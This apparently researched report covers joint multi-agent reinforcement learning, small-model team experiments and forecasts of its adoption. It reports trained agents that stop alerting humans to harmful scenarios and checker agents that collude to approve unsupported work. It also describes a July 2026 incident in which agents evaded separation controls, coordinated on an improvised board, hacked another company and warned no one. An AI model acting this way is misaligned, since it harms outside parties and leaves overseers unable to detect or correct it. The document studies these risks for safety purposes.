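Zarov and colleagues also tested whether training on a shared reward changed how the agents treat people outside the team. They modelled three scenarios on a July 2026 incident in which agents coordinated over an improvised message board and none alerted a human. They ran these scenarios 30 times at each of ten points in training.

| Scenario | Harmful act | Reports to humans after 50 updates | Later reports |
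|---|---|---|---|
| Takeover | No agent took control from a human committee | 100% of runs | At most 7% from update 100 |
| Cyberattack | No agent joined an attack to pass an impossible test | 77% of runs | 0–3% from update 150 |
| Unsafe product | At least 99% of engineers refused to sign a false safety report | 68% of engineers | 36% at the lowest, 53% at the end |

In the first two scenarios, reporting fell to almost nothing and stayed there. In the third, it returned to 68% by update 190 before falling again, and the difference between the first and last measurements is small enough to be due to chance. The agents usually still recognised the problem. In the cyberattack scenario, at least one agent considered alerting the evaluations team in 97–100% of runs up to update 180, but this fell to 70% at the end.

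The decline may have happened because the training rewarded work inside the team and never rewarded telling an outsider about a problem. The experiments do not establish this, since they include no figures from before reinforcement learning and no single-agent model trained on the same tasks. The decline may have little to do with the shared reward.

Training with a shared reward also did not make the agents more cooperative in general. In one game, eight agents could each choose a safe payoff or a larger one that required at least six of them to cooperate. The share choosing to cooperate fell from 98% before training to 56% after. The agents' reasoning showed more concern that others would not join in, but it did not become more openly selfish.

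A developer might count the loss of reporting as a drawback of joint training, even if the agents never do anything harmful. If an agent refuses to join an attack but tells nobody, the attack continues. Nine agents working for hours also write far more than a person can read, so their reports are one of the cheapest ways for a developer to learn that something has gone wrong. Without them, the developer has to pay for more monitoring or risk hearing about problems from a customer.

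Training could restore the reports, and Zarov and colleagues plan to try rewarding them. This would require realistic scenarios and a grader that can tell a justified report from a false alarm, since rewarding every report would teach agents to send useless ones. It may also require assigning credit more precisely than a team score does. *PROVE* (Liu, 2026) studied agents that check each other's work and gradually start to approve it without the required evidence. Liu rewarded each verdict based on the evidence behind it, and credited each model call with the outcome it controlled. This collusion fell from 65% to 1%, with no detectable change in the task completion rate.

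## Small-model experiments with matched budgets

Avalon-M1 left open whether joint training beats spending the same resources on agents that work alone, because General Reasoning could not afford to train a single agent for comparison. Both kinds of training are cheap with tiny models and toy tasks. Jha and colleagues at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for AI compared the two in their s³ experiments, published in November 2026. Teams and solo agents had the same problems, number of agent attempts per update and token allowance per agent.

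Without matched budgets, teams can look better than they are. In *At Equal Inference Cost, Multi-Agent Structure Does Not Beat a Single Frozen Agent* (2026), a team with frozen weights only tied with a single agent, even when the team had two to three times the computation. Prompted teams have done better in other tests, such as those by Wang and colleagues. *PACE* (2026) attributes one such disagreement to differences in the tasks and in what each study held equal, since one study matched the number of steps and the other matched the number of thinking tokens.

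### How s³ trains a team

In training, each team has four agents with no leader or roles, and sending messages is optional. The harness notifies an agent when a message arrives, but the agent has to call a tool to read it. Agents cannot see each other's reasoning or tool results, so they can cooperate only through messages. Their names change with every attempt, so they cannot learn to rely on a particular teammate.

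The whole team gets one reward:

R = S × (1 − λ × share of the team's token allowance used)

S is 1 if at least one agent reaches the right answer and 0 otherwise, and λ is 0.25. Four agents with 8,192 tokens each have a combined allowance of 32,768. If they succeed after writing a quarter of that, R = 1 − 0.25 × 0.25 ≈ 0.94. A successful team that uses its whole allowance gets 0.75, and a failed team gets 0 regardless of how much it wrote. Any success therefore scores higher than any failure, and a failing team gains nothing by giving up early.

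When all eight attempts at a problem succeed, a plain pass/fail reward gives no training signal, but the token cost still does. Because advantages are divided by the standard deviation, the pressure to be brief can then be as strong as the earlier pressure to be right. Suppose seven teams get a reward of 0.94 and a wordier one gets 0.90. The wordy team's advantage is −2.65, the same as if it had been the only failure among the eight under a pass/fail reward.

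### Which tasks leave room for cooperation

In the first task, each of four agents gets a private number from 1 to 99, and at least one agent has to submit all four numbers in ascending order. An agent working alone would have to guess the other three, with about a 1 in 160,000 chance of being right, so running more separate agents would barely help.

A team succeeds only if its messages get through. Suppose each transfer of a number works with probability q, which covers sending it, reading it and recording it correctly. An agent needs N − 1 transfers to have every number, so its chance is q^(N−1) if they are independent. Any of the N agents may be the one that succeeds, so the team's chance is at most

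N × q^(N−1)

or 1, if that is smaller. The exponent eventually dominates, and large teams fail unless q is very close to 1. For one particular agent to have a 90% chance of collecting everything, q has to be 96.5% in a team of four and 99.3% in a team of sixteen. The error rate per transfer has to fall to about a fifth.

The second task is to find the exit of a maze, which any agent could do alone. If each of N separate agents succeeds with probability p, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − (1 − p)^N, the best-of-N formula. The table shows both models, with q = 0.7 and p = 1/3.

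| Agents | Pooling numbers: upper limit | Searching separately | Most that cooperation could add to the search |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 100% | 80% | 20 points |
| 8 | 66% | 96% | 4 points |
| 16 | 8% | 99.8% | 0.2 points |

Joint training can therefore help most where agents hold facts that others need, because no amount of separate sampling can replace sharing those facts. When agents are searching for an answer, joint training can help only while separate agents still fail fairly often. A developer can close the remaining gap by running more separate agents, provided a program can recognise the right answer.

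As in the collaboration-tax puzzles, developers can often avoid the pooling problem by giving one agent all the information. They cannot do this when the material is too large for one agent's context window or when agents discover facts separately while they work.

### Learning to share a number

The number task used Qwen3-0.6B, a model with 0.6 billion parameters. After 200 updates, the shared reward had raised success on new problems from 2% to 93%. Jha and colleagues also trained two other versions with the same number of team attempts. The version trained to imitate successful teams reached 35%, and the one that rewarded each agent only for its own answer reached 13%.

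The imitation version copied everything that successful teams wrote, including their redundant messages, and learned nothing from failed teams. Training on the shared reward used both successes and failures, so it could pick out the habits that helped teams succeed. Early in training, about half the teams had an agent that never sent its number, and most of the others exchanged direct messages. The few teams in which every agent broadcast its number exactly once succeeded 30 percentage points more often than teams that conversed about the same problem. Training reinforced that pattern, and by the end about 80% of teams followed it.

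The agents also became much quicker. Their typical first thought shrank from more than 700 words to 65, and they almost stopped reading their inbox before sending their own number. Broadcasting first saves time because no teammate has to wait for the number or ask for it.

The prompt already told the agents to share their number, read messages and keep track of who had sent what, and it included an example of a broadcast, so the result does not show that the agents invented a protocol. Training mainly taught a very small model to follow these instructions reliably. A larger model might do so without training, much as simple instructions removed a substantial part of the collaboration tax in the puzzles of Sun, Wang and colleagues. The jump from 2% to 93% partly reflects how weak the starting model was, and Jha and colleagues did not test a larger model with the same prompt.

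In 71% of the teams that failed in the second half of training, an agent had received every number but submitted at least one wrong one, so most of the remaining failures had little to do with teamwork. Having agents practice copying lists on their own might fix many of these errors.

### Why agents with individual rewards fell silent

When each agent is rewarded only for its own answer, sending its number helps its teammates but doesn't increase its own reward. Late in training, agents that never sent a message were right 5.6% of the time, compared with 1.8% for agents that did, but the silent agents' teams succeeded about 6 percentage points less often. The individual-reward update compares all 32 agents that attempted a problem, so it reinforced silence.

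This is a social dilemma, where each member does better by holding back but everyone does worse if all of them do. If just two agents withhold their numbers, every agent is missing at least one, so nobody can submit a full list without guessing. A shared reward removes the conflict because an agent gains whenever any teammate answers correctly.

The agents do not seem to have chosen silence as a strategy. Late in training, those that never sent a message mentioned reward or credit in only 1% of their thoughts, and nearly half of their thoughts included a plan to send their number. Many had been interrupted by a teammate's message during their first long thought, and after reading it they turned to their inbox and never sent their own. Of the agents interrupted in this way, 54% never sent anything, compared with 16% of the others. Individual rewards created no pressure to correct this habit,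 while agents trained with the shared reward learned to send before an interruption could occur.

The difference between 93% and 13% is strong evidence for using a shared reward in tasks like this. But individual rewards are an unusually poor choice when an agent can only be useful by helping another agent. A developer could also reward agents separately for useful messages, as Chen, Lin and colleagues did, but s³ has no version that does this.

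### Dividing up a maze

The maze has three doors at each junction and three junctions on every path, which gives 27 possible exits. The doors appear in the same order for every agent, so agents with similar habits waste effort searching the same branch. Searching the whole maze can take 780 moves, which is usually more than a single agent's budget allows.

Jha and colleagues first trained a 1.7-billion-parameter model to imitate scripted explorers in smaller mazes. Scripted explorers in teams announced which branch they were taking and reported the branches they had exhausted. Scripted solo explorers ran the same search without messages. In reinforcement learning, each update then used either 128 attempts by teams of four or 512 attempts by single agents, on the same 16 mazes.

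| Version, tested with four agents | Before reinforcement learning | After |
|---|---|---|
| Team with shared reward | 84.9% | 89.6% |
| Team with individual rewards | 84.9% | 90.6% |
| Team with shared reward but no messages | 69.8% | 70.3% |
| Separate agents trained alone | 81.8% | 80.2% |
| Team with shared reward, no demonstrations | 2.6% | 13.5% |
| Separate agents trained alone, no demonstrations | 12.0% | 15.1% |

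The team beat four separate agents by 9.4 percentage points, about half of what cooperation could have added. This lead was statistically significant before correcting for multiple comparisons, but not after. With six agents, the lead was 7.3 points and remained significant after the correction. With eight or more, it disappeared, as the formula for separate search predicts.

About a third of the lead at four agents came from the demonstrations, since the team was already 3.1 points ahead before reinforcement learning. The rest came during reinforcement learning, when the team gained 4.7 points and the separate agents fell by 1.6, though that fall could be chance. Solo training raised each agent's success rate on the training mazes from 36.0% to 38.7%. But it rewards each agent for its own result, so it doesn't discourage all four from failing on the same mazes.

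Removing messages lowered the team's score by 19 points. This overstates the value of communication, because the version without messages began from a model that had imitated explorers with messages. Its agents tended to take the first door and could not learn that a teammate had taken it too. A fairer comparison is with agents that had never had messages. They spread themselves almost evenly over the three doors, and four of them scored 10 points higher.

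Individual rewards worked as well as shared ones here. Jha and colleagues explain that any agent can reach the exit, so reports from teammates help each agent earn its own reward. That gives agents a good reason to read reports but a weaker reason to send them, because only the first agent to reach the exit is rewarded and reporting a dead end helps its rivals. The demonstrations may be a better explanation, since the agents kept using the two scripted kinds of message throughout training and 200 updates may have been too few to change that behavior.

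Without demonstrations, the team had no significant advantage over separate agents. Its members took the first door on 99.9% of first moves, so the reward had hardly any division of work to reinforce. In the number task, by contrast, some teams happened to broadcast properly from the start. Reinforcement learning can strengthen cooperation that occasionally occurs by chance, but it may need demonstrations when good cooperation almost never does.

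Training with the shared reward was also slow to correct unreliable messages. In 32% of failed teams, some agent had read a false report that the branch containing the exit was empty. Teams with such a report succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 89% for the others. Over training, the share of teams in which an agent read any false report fell only from 12% to 10%, which could be chance. Separate credit might help here, because a program could easily check each report against the sender's path.

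When working alone, an agent from the trained team scored 8.3 points lower than an agent trained alone. Avalon-M1 compares its team with the same team-trained model working alone. If larger models behave similarly, these comparisons may make the team look better than it would against a model trained to work alone. A developer that wants one model to work both alone and in a team will probably have to train it for both.

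### More agents than in training

Jha and colleagues tested the trained models in teams of up to sixteen without further training. In the number task, teams of eight using the shared-reward version succeeded about 55% of the time, compared with about 2% for the version that imitated successful teams. With twelve agents, the shared-reward version still led both others by 18 points. With sixteen, all the methods performed poorly.

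The decline was steeper than a constant error rate would explain. If each transfer worked 92% of the time, an agent in a team of eight would collect everything 56% of the time, and an agent in a team of twelve would do so 40% of the time. Transfers probably became less reliable as the teams grew. An agent in a team of four may have heard from any of 2³ = 8 combinations of teammates, but in a team of sixteen there are 2¹⁵ = 32,768. The agent has to learn a general rule, such as waiting for N − 1 different senders, but it trained only with N = 4. Training with larger or varied teams might help, but Jha and colleagues did not try it.

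These results come from two tasks, very small models and one training run per condition. The error margins come from six rounds of testing on the same 32 problems, so they don't measure how much results would vary between training runs. A second run would be unlikely to reverse the gap between 93% and 13%, but it could easily change the 9-point lead in the maze.

### A team trained for about $50

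The number task is cheap enough for hobbyists. *Swarms, Flocks, Gangs* (2026), a tutorial from the open-model host Hugging Face, includes an example that takes about five hours on two H200 graphics chips and costs roughly $50. Four agents share one 0.6-billion-parameter model and exchange private numbers. The training rewards the team and penalizes token use.

oaoage's *TRL* (2026), a Japanese summary of the tutorial, reports that the success rate rose from 6.6% in the first five of 75 updates to 82.3% in the last five. The number of tokens written per team fell from about 13,000 to 8,000. A second run, with Hugging Face's own training library, reached 60.9% on new problems after 50 updates, so the general result is repeatable, though its exact size is not.

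The tutorial also compares training with giving the untrained team more attempts. Keeping the best of eight attempts solved 37.5% of problems and used about 103,000 tokens per problem. At a success rate of 6.6% per attempt, the untrained team would need about 26 attempts, or roughly 340,000 tokens per problem, to match the trained team's 82%. The trained team needs about 8,000. When a developer runs a task many times, training can quickly save more compute than it uses.

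Researchers can study joint training for $50, but using it to train a useful model would cost much more. An attempt by nine agents with 50,000 tokens each is about 45 times as long as the average attempt here, and a model that uses 12 billion parameters per token, like Avalon-M1, needs 20 times the computation for each token. By this crude estimate, the same number of attempts would cost around $45,000, and harder tasks would need many more attempts. A small company could still afford that. The low price of toy experiments matters mainly because many more researchers can now compare methods and repeat each other's runs.

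### A high reward with an idle partner

Mao and Perrault (2026), in *Training Small LLMs as Spatial Multi-Agent Policies*, found that a trained team can also score well in simple video games without cooperating. They used models with 2 to 4 billion parameters and gave each agent its own adapter, a small set of trainable weights on top of a shared frozen model. At each decision, an agent picked from a list of feasible actions, such as putting an onion in a pot. All the agents received the same advantage, based on the team's score.

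In one kitchen of the cooking game Overcooked, either of the two cooks can make soup alone. Training raised the team's deliveries from 0.2 to 6.8 per episode, but this increase doesn't show good teamwork, because the cooks never handed each other anything. Loading onions made up 69% of one cook's choices, and that cook also did the later steps. The other chose to wait 72% of the time.

Mao and Perrault then ran each cook alone. One delivered 4 soups and the other 2, so both had learned the whole job. The less busy cook probably helped somewhat, since the other delivered fewer soups alone than the pair did together. Still, most of the reward came from work that needed no cooperation, and a developer could have trained one agent to do it more cheaply.

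In a second kitchen, one cook has the ingredients and the other has the pots, so they have to pass items across a counter. The trained pair delivered 7.6 soups per episode, and each cook alone delivered none. The same training method produced cooperation when the task required it, but very little otherwise. This is consistent with the two s³ tasks, where the shared reward was essential for pooling numbers but made no difference in the maze.

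The score can also understate an improvement. In a game where seven agents pick apples from six patches, a patch dies once its last apple is gone. Training raised the harvest from 77 to 98 apples, but it had a larger effect on how many patches survived. The untrained agents had destroyed all six by about halfway through the episode, while the trained agents kept about 2.5 alive to the end. Keeping patches alive would matter much more in a longer game.

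In another game, where apples grow only if somebody cleans a river, the agents needed separate adapters to take on different roles. Seven agents with separate adapters split into cleaners and pickers and collected 93 apples, while agents sharing one adapter all drifted towards the same behaviour and collected almost none. This result may not apply to s³ and Avalon-M1, whose agents share all their weights but can write to each other and so give themselves different contexts. Mao and Perrault compared the adapters in only one training run, and they checked the particular roles in only one.

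Developers of larger teams could also test each agent by running it alone, which takes little compute. Under the s³ reward, an idle agent is not a problem in itself, because it writes no tokens and so doesn't lower the team's reward. If one agent can do the job, it is efficient for the others to idle. But the training was wasteful, because the developer paid to run a whole team and got only one competent agent.

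## Forecasts of when joint training becomes standard

Few people have predicted when joint training will become standard. The clearest dated forecast, from April 2025, is for the swarm stage, the highest of the three thresholds. Most other statements are undated plans or general expectations that teams of agents will become more important.

### A thousand copies in March 2027

*AI 2027*, a scenario by the AI Futures Project, follows a fictional leading company called OpenBrain. In March 2027, OpenBrain has just automated coding and uses its AI programmers to build training environments for skills its model still lacks, including large-scale coordination. One kind of task provides a few hundred graphics chips and a research problem, with the instruction that "you and a thousand other copies must work together to make research progress". More impressive research earns a higher score.

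In this forecast, joint training starts only after coding is automated, because building good environments takes a lot of engineering. It also requires a way to grade how impressive a piece of research is, and the scenario assumes that models have become good at this. The fictional company OpenBrain keeps the resulting model to itself at first. If a real company did the same, outsiders might not learn about the training until much later.

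The forecasters were much less certain about everything after 2026, and thought progress in 2027 could plausibly be up to about five times slower or faster than they describe. In July 2025 they moved their median date for a superhuman coder 1.5 years later, but still considered 2027 a serious possibility. The same delay would put the thousand-copy training around September 2028. Eli Lifland, one of the forecasters, already had a median of 2030 for the superhuman coder when the scenario came out. The AI Futures Project revised its timelines again in August 2026, using more methods for forecasting coding automation.

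By December 2026, a thousand agents no longer seems like a large number, since OpenAI ran about 10,000 on the Navier–Stokes problem. The cost depends mostly on how long each agent works. At the public price of about $50 per million output tokens that Willison used for that project, a thousand agents writing 50,000 tokens each cost $2,500 per attempt. An update with 64 problems and eight attempts at each costs $1.28 million, and 200 updates cost $256 million. The developer's own costs might be a tenth of that. But the Navier–Stokes agents wrote about 13 million tokens each, and at that length 200 updates would cost about $67 billion at the public price. A leading company could afford to train a thousand agents together on short tasks by March 2027, but not on research projects as long as the Navier–Stokes one.

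### Plans without dates

The Decoder's *What comes after o1* reported that OpenAI began recruiting for a multi-agent research team after it released o1, its first reasoning model. Noam Brown, a researcher on that team, explained its aim in a June 2025 interview, Latent Space's *Scaling Test Time Compute to Multi-Agent Civilizations*. People in the Stone Age had the same anatomy as people today but could not build a nuclear reactor, a difference Brown attributes to billions of people cooperating and competing over thousands of years. He thinks that billions of AIs could build up something similar. This describes a research direction and does not forecast when any developer will train a team end to end.

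OpenAI has since confirmed, in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (August 2026), that it trains and deploys systems whose agents communicate while working on the same task. A fraction of its training and evaluation samples let a model delegate work to other agents. CyberScoop quotes the company's technical report as listing "multiagent collaboration" among the abilities one internal model gained from training.

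This is the best evidence so far that the industry is approaching the middle threshold, common practice, because OpenAI is one of the leading developers. It also makes it more likely that the Navier–Stokes agents were trained to work together, although OpenAI does not say so about that model. But OpenAI does not explain which agents' weights it updates based on the team's final result. If it updates only the delegating agent's weights, the training is no more end to end than Kimi's.

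General Reasoning, which made Avalon-M1, is working on algorithms, environments and computing power for longer agent tasks, according to AI Engineer (2026). ZenML's *Scaling Reinforcement Learning for Long-Horizon Agent Tasks* (2026) describes a goal of handling tasks that may require billions of tokens. Training hundreds of agents on such tasks would be a much larger step than Avalon-M1.

### What other observers expect

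In *Lessons from Recent Multi-Agent Safety Incidents* (August 2026), Anderson of the Cooperative AI Foundation expects developers to do more multi-agent training, and more complex kinds, as they prepare agents for larger tasks. At the time, public information showed only subagent training, where a model learns to carry out work for a coordinator. DeepSeek's team training, which penalizes waiting time, fits the prediction. The prediction has no date and mainly concerns the spread of joint training among leading developers.

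*Opponent Shaping, Steganography and the rise of Multi-Agent Systems* (Virani, 2026) bases a similar expectation on speed. One agent cannot explore every approach to an open question in a reasonable time, so developers run several in parallel. Virani, who writes for an investment firm, thinks training them may eventually require new methods, including better ways to divide credit among them. Avalon-M1 worked without dividing credit at all, which weakens the case for needing those methods soon, at least for small teams.

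Some arguments for using teams of agents don't support training them jointly. *The Future of AI Is Many, Not One* (Singer and Garzino Demo, 2026) draws on research into complex systems, science and organisations to argue that large, diverse groups usually make the most intellectual progress. Joint training with one set of weights could make the members more alike, as happened when Mao and Perrault's apple-picking agents shared an adapter. Someone who accepts the argument for diversity might prefer to combine models that different companies trained separately.

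Anthropic's *Patterns and problems in emerging multiagent systems* (2026) predicts that real-world interactions between agents will increase soon. Many of these agents will work for different owners, so nobody could give them a shared reward. Their developers will want models that work well with unfamiliar agents, which is a different goal from making a team efficient.

Expectations like these can be right about the direction and still be little help in predicting the timing. OpenAI's *Learning to cooperate, compete, and communicate* (2017) described competitive multi-agent environments as stepping stones to artificial general intelligence and warned that they would take much more research. Over the next several years, the largest advances in language models came from training them one at a time.

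### The precedent of reasoning models

Jha and colleagues expect joint training to succeed because learned behaviour has often outperformed behaviour designed by hand. Brown gives the recent example of reasoning models. Before they existed, engineers built complicated systems that called a model such as GPT-4o many times to make it reason. Reasoning models then did better when simply given the question. Brown expects larger and better models to make much of today's scaffolding unnecessary too.

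The same history shows how quickly a method can become standard. In late 2021, Brown thought a general method of reasoning would take a long time to find. By about October 2023, OpenAI's results had convinced Brown that the company had found one. OpenAI released o1 in 2024, and DeepSeek, Anthropic and Google DeepMind followed within about half a year. One researcher who left OpenAI before the release thought colleagues were exaggerating the method's importance, then saw a rival company change its whole research agenda because of it. If one developer showed a similarly large gain from joint training, most of the others could adopt it within a year.

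Nobody has yet shown such a gain. Avalon-M1's teams and LEAD-RL beat the best simpler alternatives by only about one point in accuracy. The results on speed are better, but a rival has less reason to change its research agenda for faster answers than for answers that systems couldn't produce before.

The precedent can also count against teams. Brown thinks the ideal harness is no harness, and a team depends on a harness for its mailboxes, task boards and roles. A stronger single agent could make a team of ten unnecessary, just as reasoning models replaced those systems of many calls. Learned behaviour would then have replaced hand design without any joint training.

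Brown also thinks reasoning training would have achieved almost nothing with a model as weak as GPT-2, because a model needs some ability before extra thinking helps. Joint training may also require a minimum level of ability, which would explain why the small models in the s³ maze needed demonstrations. A more capable model would more often cooperate well by chance. Better single models may therefore make joint training easier while reducing the need for it on today's tasks.

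The video game Dota 2 provides an older precedent. OpenAI trained the five programs in its team, OpenAI Five, first in one-against-one matches and then as a team, according to the World Economic Forum's *These five algorithms worked together to beat humans at a video game* (2018). Developers of language models seem to be following the same order, training individual skill before teamwork. But Dota 2 requires five players, while these developers can often use one agent.

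Go is a worse guide to what language models might achieve by training together. Programs became superhuman at Go by playing against themselves, but Brown points out that Go is a two-player game in which one side's gain is the other's loss. In such games, self-play leads towards a strategy that no opponent can beat on average. In other settings there is no such guarantee, and the defensive strategy that self-play finds may be useless. *Lecture 06* (2025), a set of notes on a later talk by Brown, records the same warning about relying on intuitions from Go and chess.

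### The precedent of modular engineering

Engineers often keep fast-changing parts separate so they can replace one without rebuilding the others. By analogy, AI developers would keep improving individual models and connect them with prompts and harnesses. Interconnects' *What comes next with reinforcement learning* made a related argument in 2025, comparing training on very long tasks with rare rewards to complex robotics, where end-to-end reinforcement learning is not the best method. But it was only mildly pessimistic, and also described how better infrastructure could overcome the obstacles. DeepSeek's success with contexts of up to a million tokens has since supported the optimistic view, at least for single agents.

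The argument for modularity is strongest for companies that build products on other companies' models. They cannot update closed weights, and the models change every few months. Brown advised such developers not to spend six months on scaffolding that the next model might make obsolete.

The argument is weaker for a company that trains its own models. If every agent in a team shares the same weights, the company has only one model to replace, and it will put the new model through reinforcement learning anyway. Brown notes that the data developers collect for reinforcement fine-tuning (further training on their own tasks) remains useful when a better model arrives. Team environments can also be reused. Once a company has built them and fixed the shortcuts, it has to repeat the training run for each new model, but not most of the engineering.

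Both analogies can therefore be right about different companies. Leading developers may train their models in teams while most of their customers still organise agents by prompting. The three thresholds concern the developers, so modular products could remain common after joint training becomes standard.

### Whether joint training will be necessary

The sceptical case starts with how much developers can do without joint training. A longer context removed most of Kimi K3's need for context management on BrowseComp, and simple prompts fixed several of the worst failures in other teams. Anderson cites tests by Anthropic in which a coordinated swarm found about as many software vulnerabilities as separate agents using the same number of tokens. (Anderson adds that real attacks probably benefit more from coordination.)

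A model might also learn to cooperate without sharing a reward with a team. VentureBeat reports that Google researchers trained an agent against a mix of opponents, some learning and others following fixed rules, and that it learned to adapt its behaviour to each interaction. General ability may also help. Brown once believed that developers had to explicitly build in an AI's ability to model other agents, but now thinks that models develop this understanding as they improve.

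Another possibility is that agents need only a little joint training to learn teamwork. OpenAI found rare cases in training where agents without any team tools invented ways to collaborate, and it believes this behaviour generalised from multi-agent training. If teamwork carries over easily, a developer could add a small share of team tasks to its training and never need to train large swarms. This would make joint training common practice sooner but could postpone the swarm stage indefinitely.

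Sceptics have a weaker answer on speed, because a single agent still has to write its tokens one after another. But long tasks also slow down joint training. Brown considers waiting time the best argument for long timelines in AI generally, since testing a model that thinks for three weeks takes three weeks. The Navier–Stokes proof took 88 hours. If each of 200 training updates had to wait for a new attempt of that length, the run would take about two years. If an attempt could overlap with eight updates, the lag that Taylor and Taylor normally accept, the run would still take about three months. Using teams shortens each attempt, but developers also tend to give teams longer tasks.

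### The July incident and the pauses

In July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing got around the controls meant to keep them separate. Roughly 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had improvised, according to METR (2026), which evaluates AI systems. They shared discoveries, divided up work and broke into another company's systems. Some refused to take part, and a few considered warning a human. The explainer site *The Hugging Face Incident* reports that METR found no evidence that any of them tried to warn one.

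Multi-agent training is one of the suspected causes. OpenAI linked it to the unauthorised communication and also found that agents had been too trusting in adopting each other's goals. Anderson reports that the company thinks subagent training played an important role in making agents defer to other agents. Developers therefore have a specific reason to be careful with joint training, and the fall in reports to humans during Avalon-M1's training is another.

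The resulting delays have been short so far. In August, OpenAI announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning for two weeks. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* attributes the pause to the July incident and to early evidence that its coming model Astra might have critical hacking abilities. On August 26, the company's largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold. OpenAI paused training again in September, after its agents behaved unexpectedly on US government websites, and resumed on October 1. It expects to need further pauses, according to *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites* (Condon, 2026).

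Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced in November that the company had postponed its next large pre-training run by at least six weeks. Delays of weeks matter little to a forecast that is uncertain by years. In August, Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were slowing some of their work but not stopping. Condon also reports that President Trump rejected the idea of slowing American AI development.

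New safety requirements could have a more lasting effect. OpenAI now monitors the written reasoning of its stronger models whenever they use tools in reinforcement learning. A team of agents writes more than a single agent, so it costs more to monitor. Anderson also warns that if bad behaviour still earns a high reward, adding a grader to catch it pressures agents to hide it.

The incident also gives developers a reason to do more team training that teaches agents to distrust unauthorised instructions, including from persuasive peers. OpenAI is building environments for this. Developers may change what agents learn about each other rather than abandon joint training. A second incident could change that, especially if investigators traced it to rewards for teamwork. Import AI (2026) predicts that agents will create their own communication systems more often as they become more capable, so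 another incident is quite possible.

### Estimates and signs to watch

The probabilities below are rough judgements based on this evidence. The swarm stage counts as reached here when at least one leading developer makes it a main part of training.

| Threshold | By the end of 2027 | By the end of 2029 |
|---|---|---|
| First release of a jointly trained general model | 95% | 99% |
| Common practice among leading developers | 60% | 85% |
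| Swarm stage | 20% | 50% |

DeepSeek may have passed the lowest threshold already. The common-practice stage requires only a small share of training to involve teams, and OpenAI already does some, so the main doubt is whether every agent is trained on the team's final result. Public confirmation will probably come after the practice itself, with perhaps a 35% chance by the end of 2027. The swarm stage is much harder to reach because developers would have to find gains from hundreds of agents that smaller teams cannot provide, and grade long projects reliably. Automated coding could solve some of these problems quickly, which is why the swarm estimate for 2027 is not lower.

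Several developments would justify earlier dates:

- A leading developer reports that a team's result updated the weights behind every agent in one of its main models.
- A team-trained model clearly beats a model trained only to work alone, with equal computation for both training and testing. A larger company than General Reasoning could afford this comparison.
- Training lets teams keep improving beyond the size at which prompted teams get worse.
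- Moonshot starts training Kimi's subagents along with the coordinator, which would suggest that joint training had become stable enough.

Others would justify later dates:

- Prompted teams match jointly trained ones in both accuracy and speed, using equally capable models and the same number of tokens.
- Customers rarely pay extra for faster answers from a team.
- A developer or government restricts messages between agents during training, perhaps after another incident.

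A larger swarm in a product such as Kimi should barely change the estimates.
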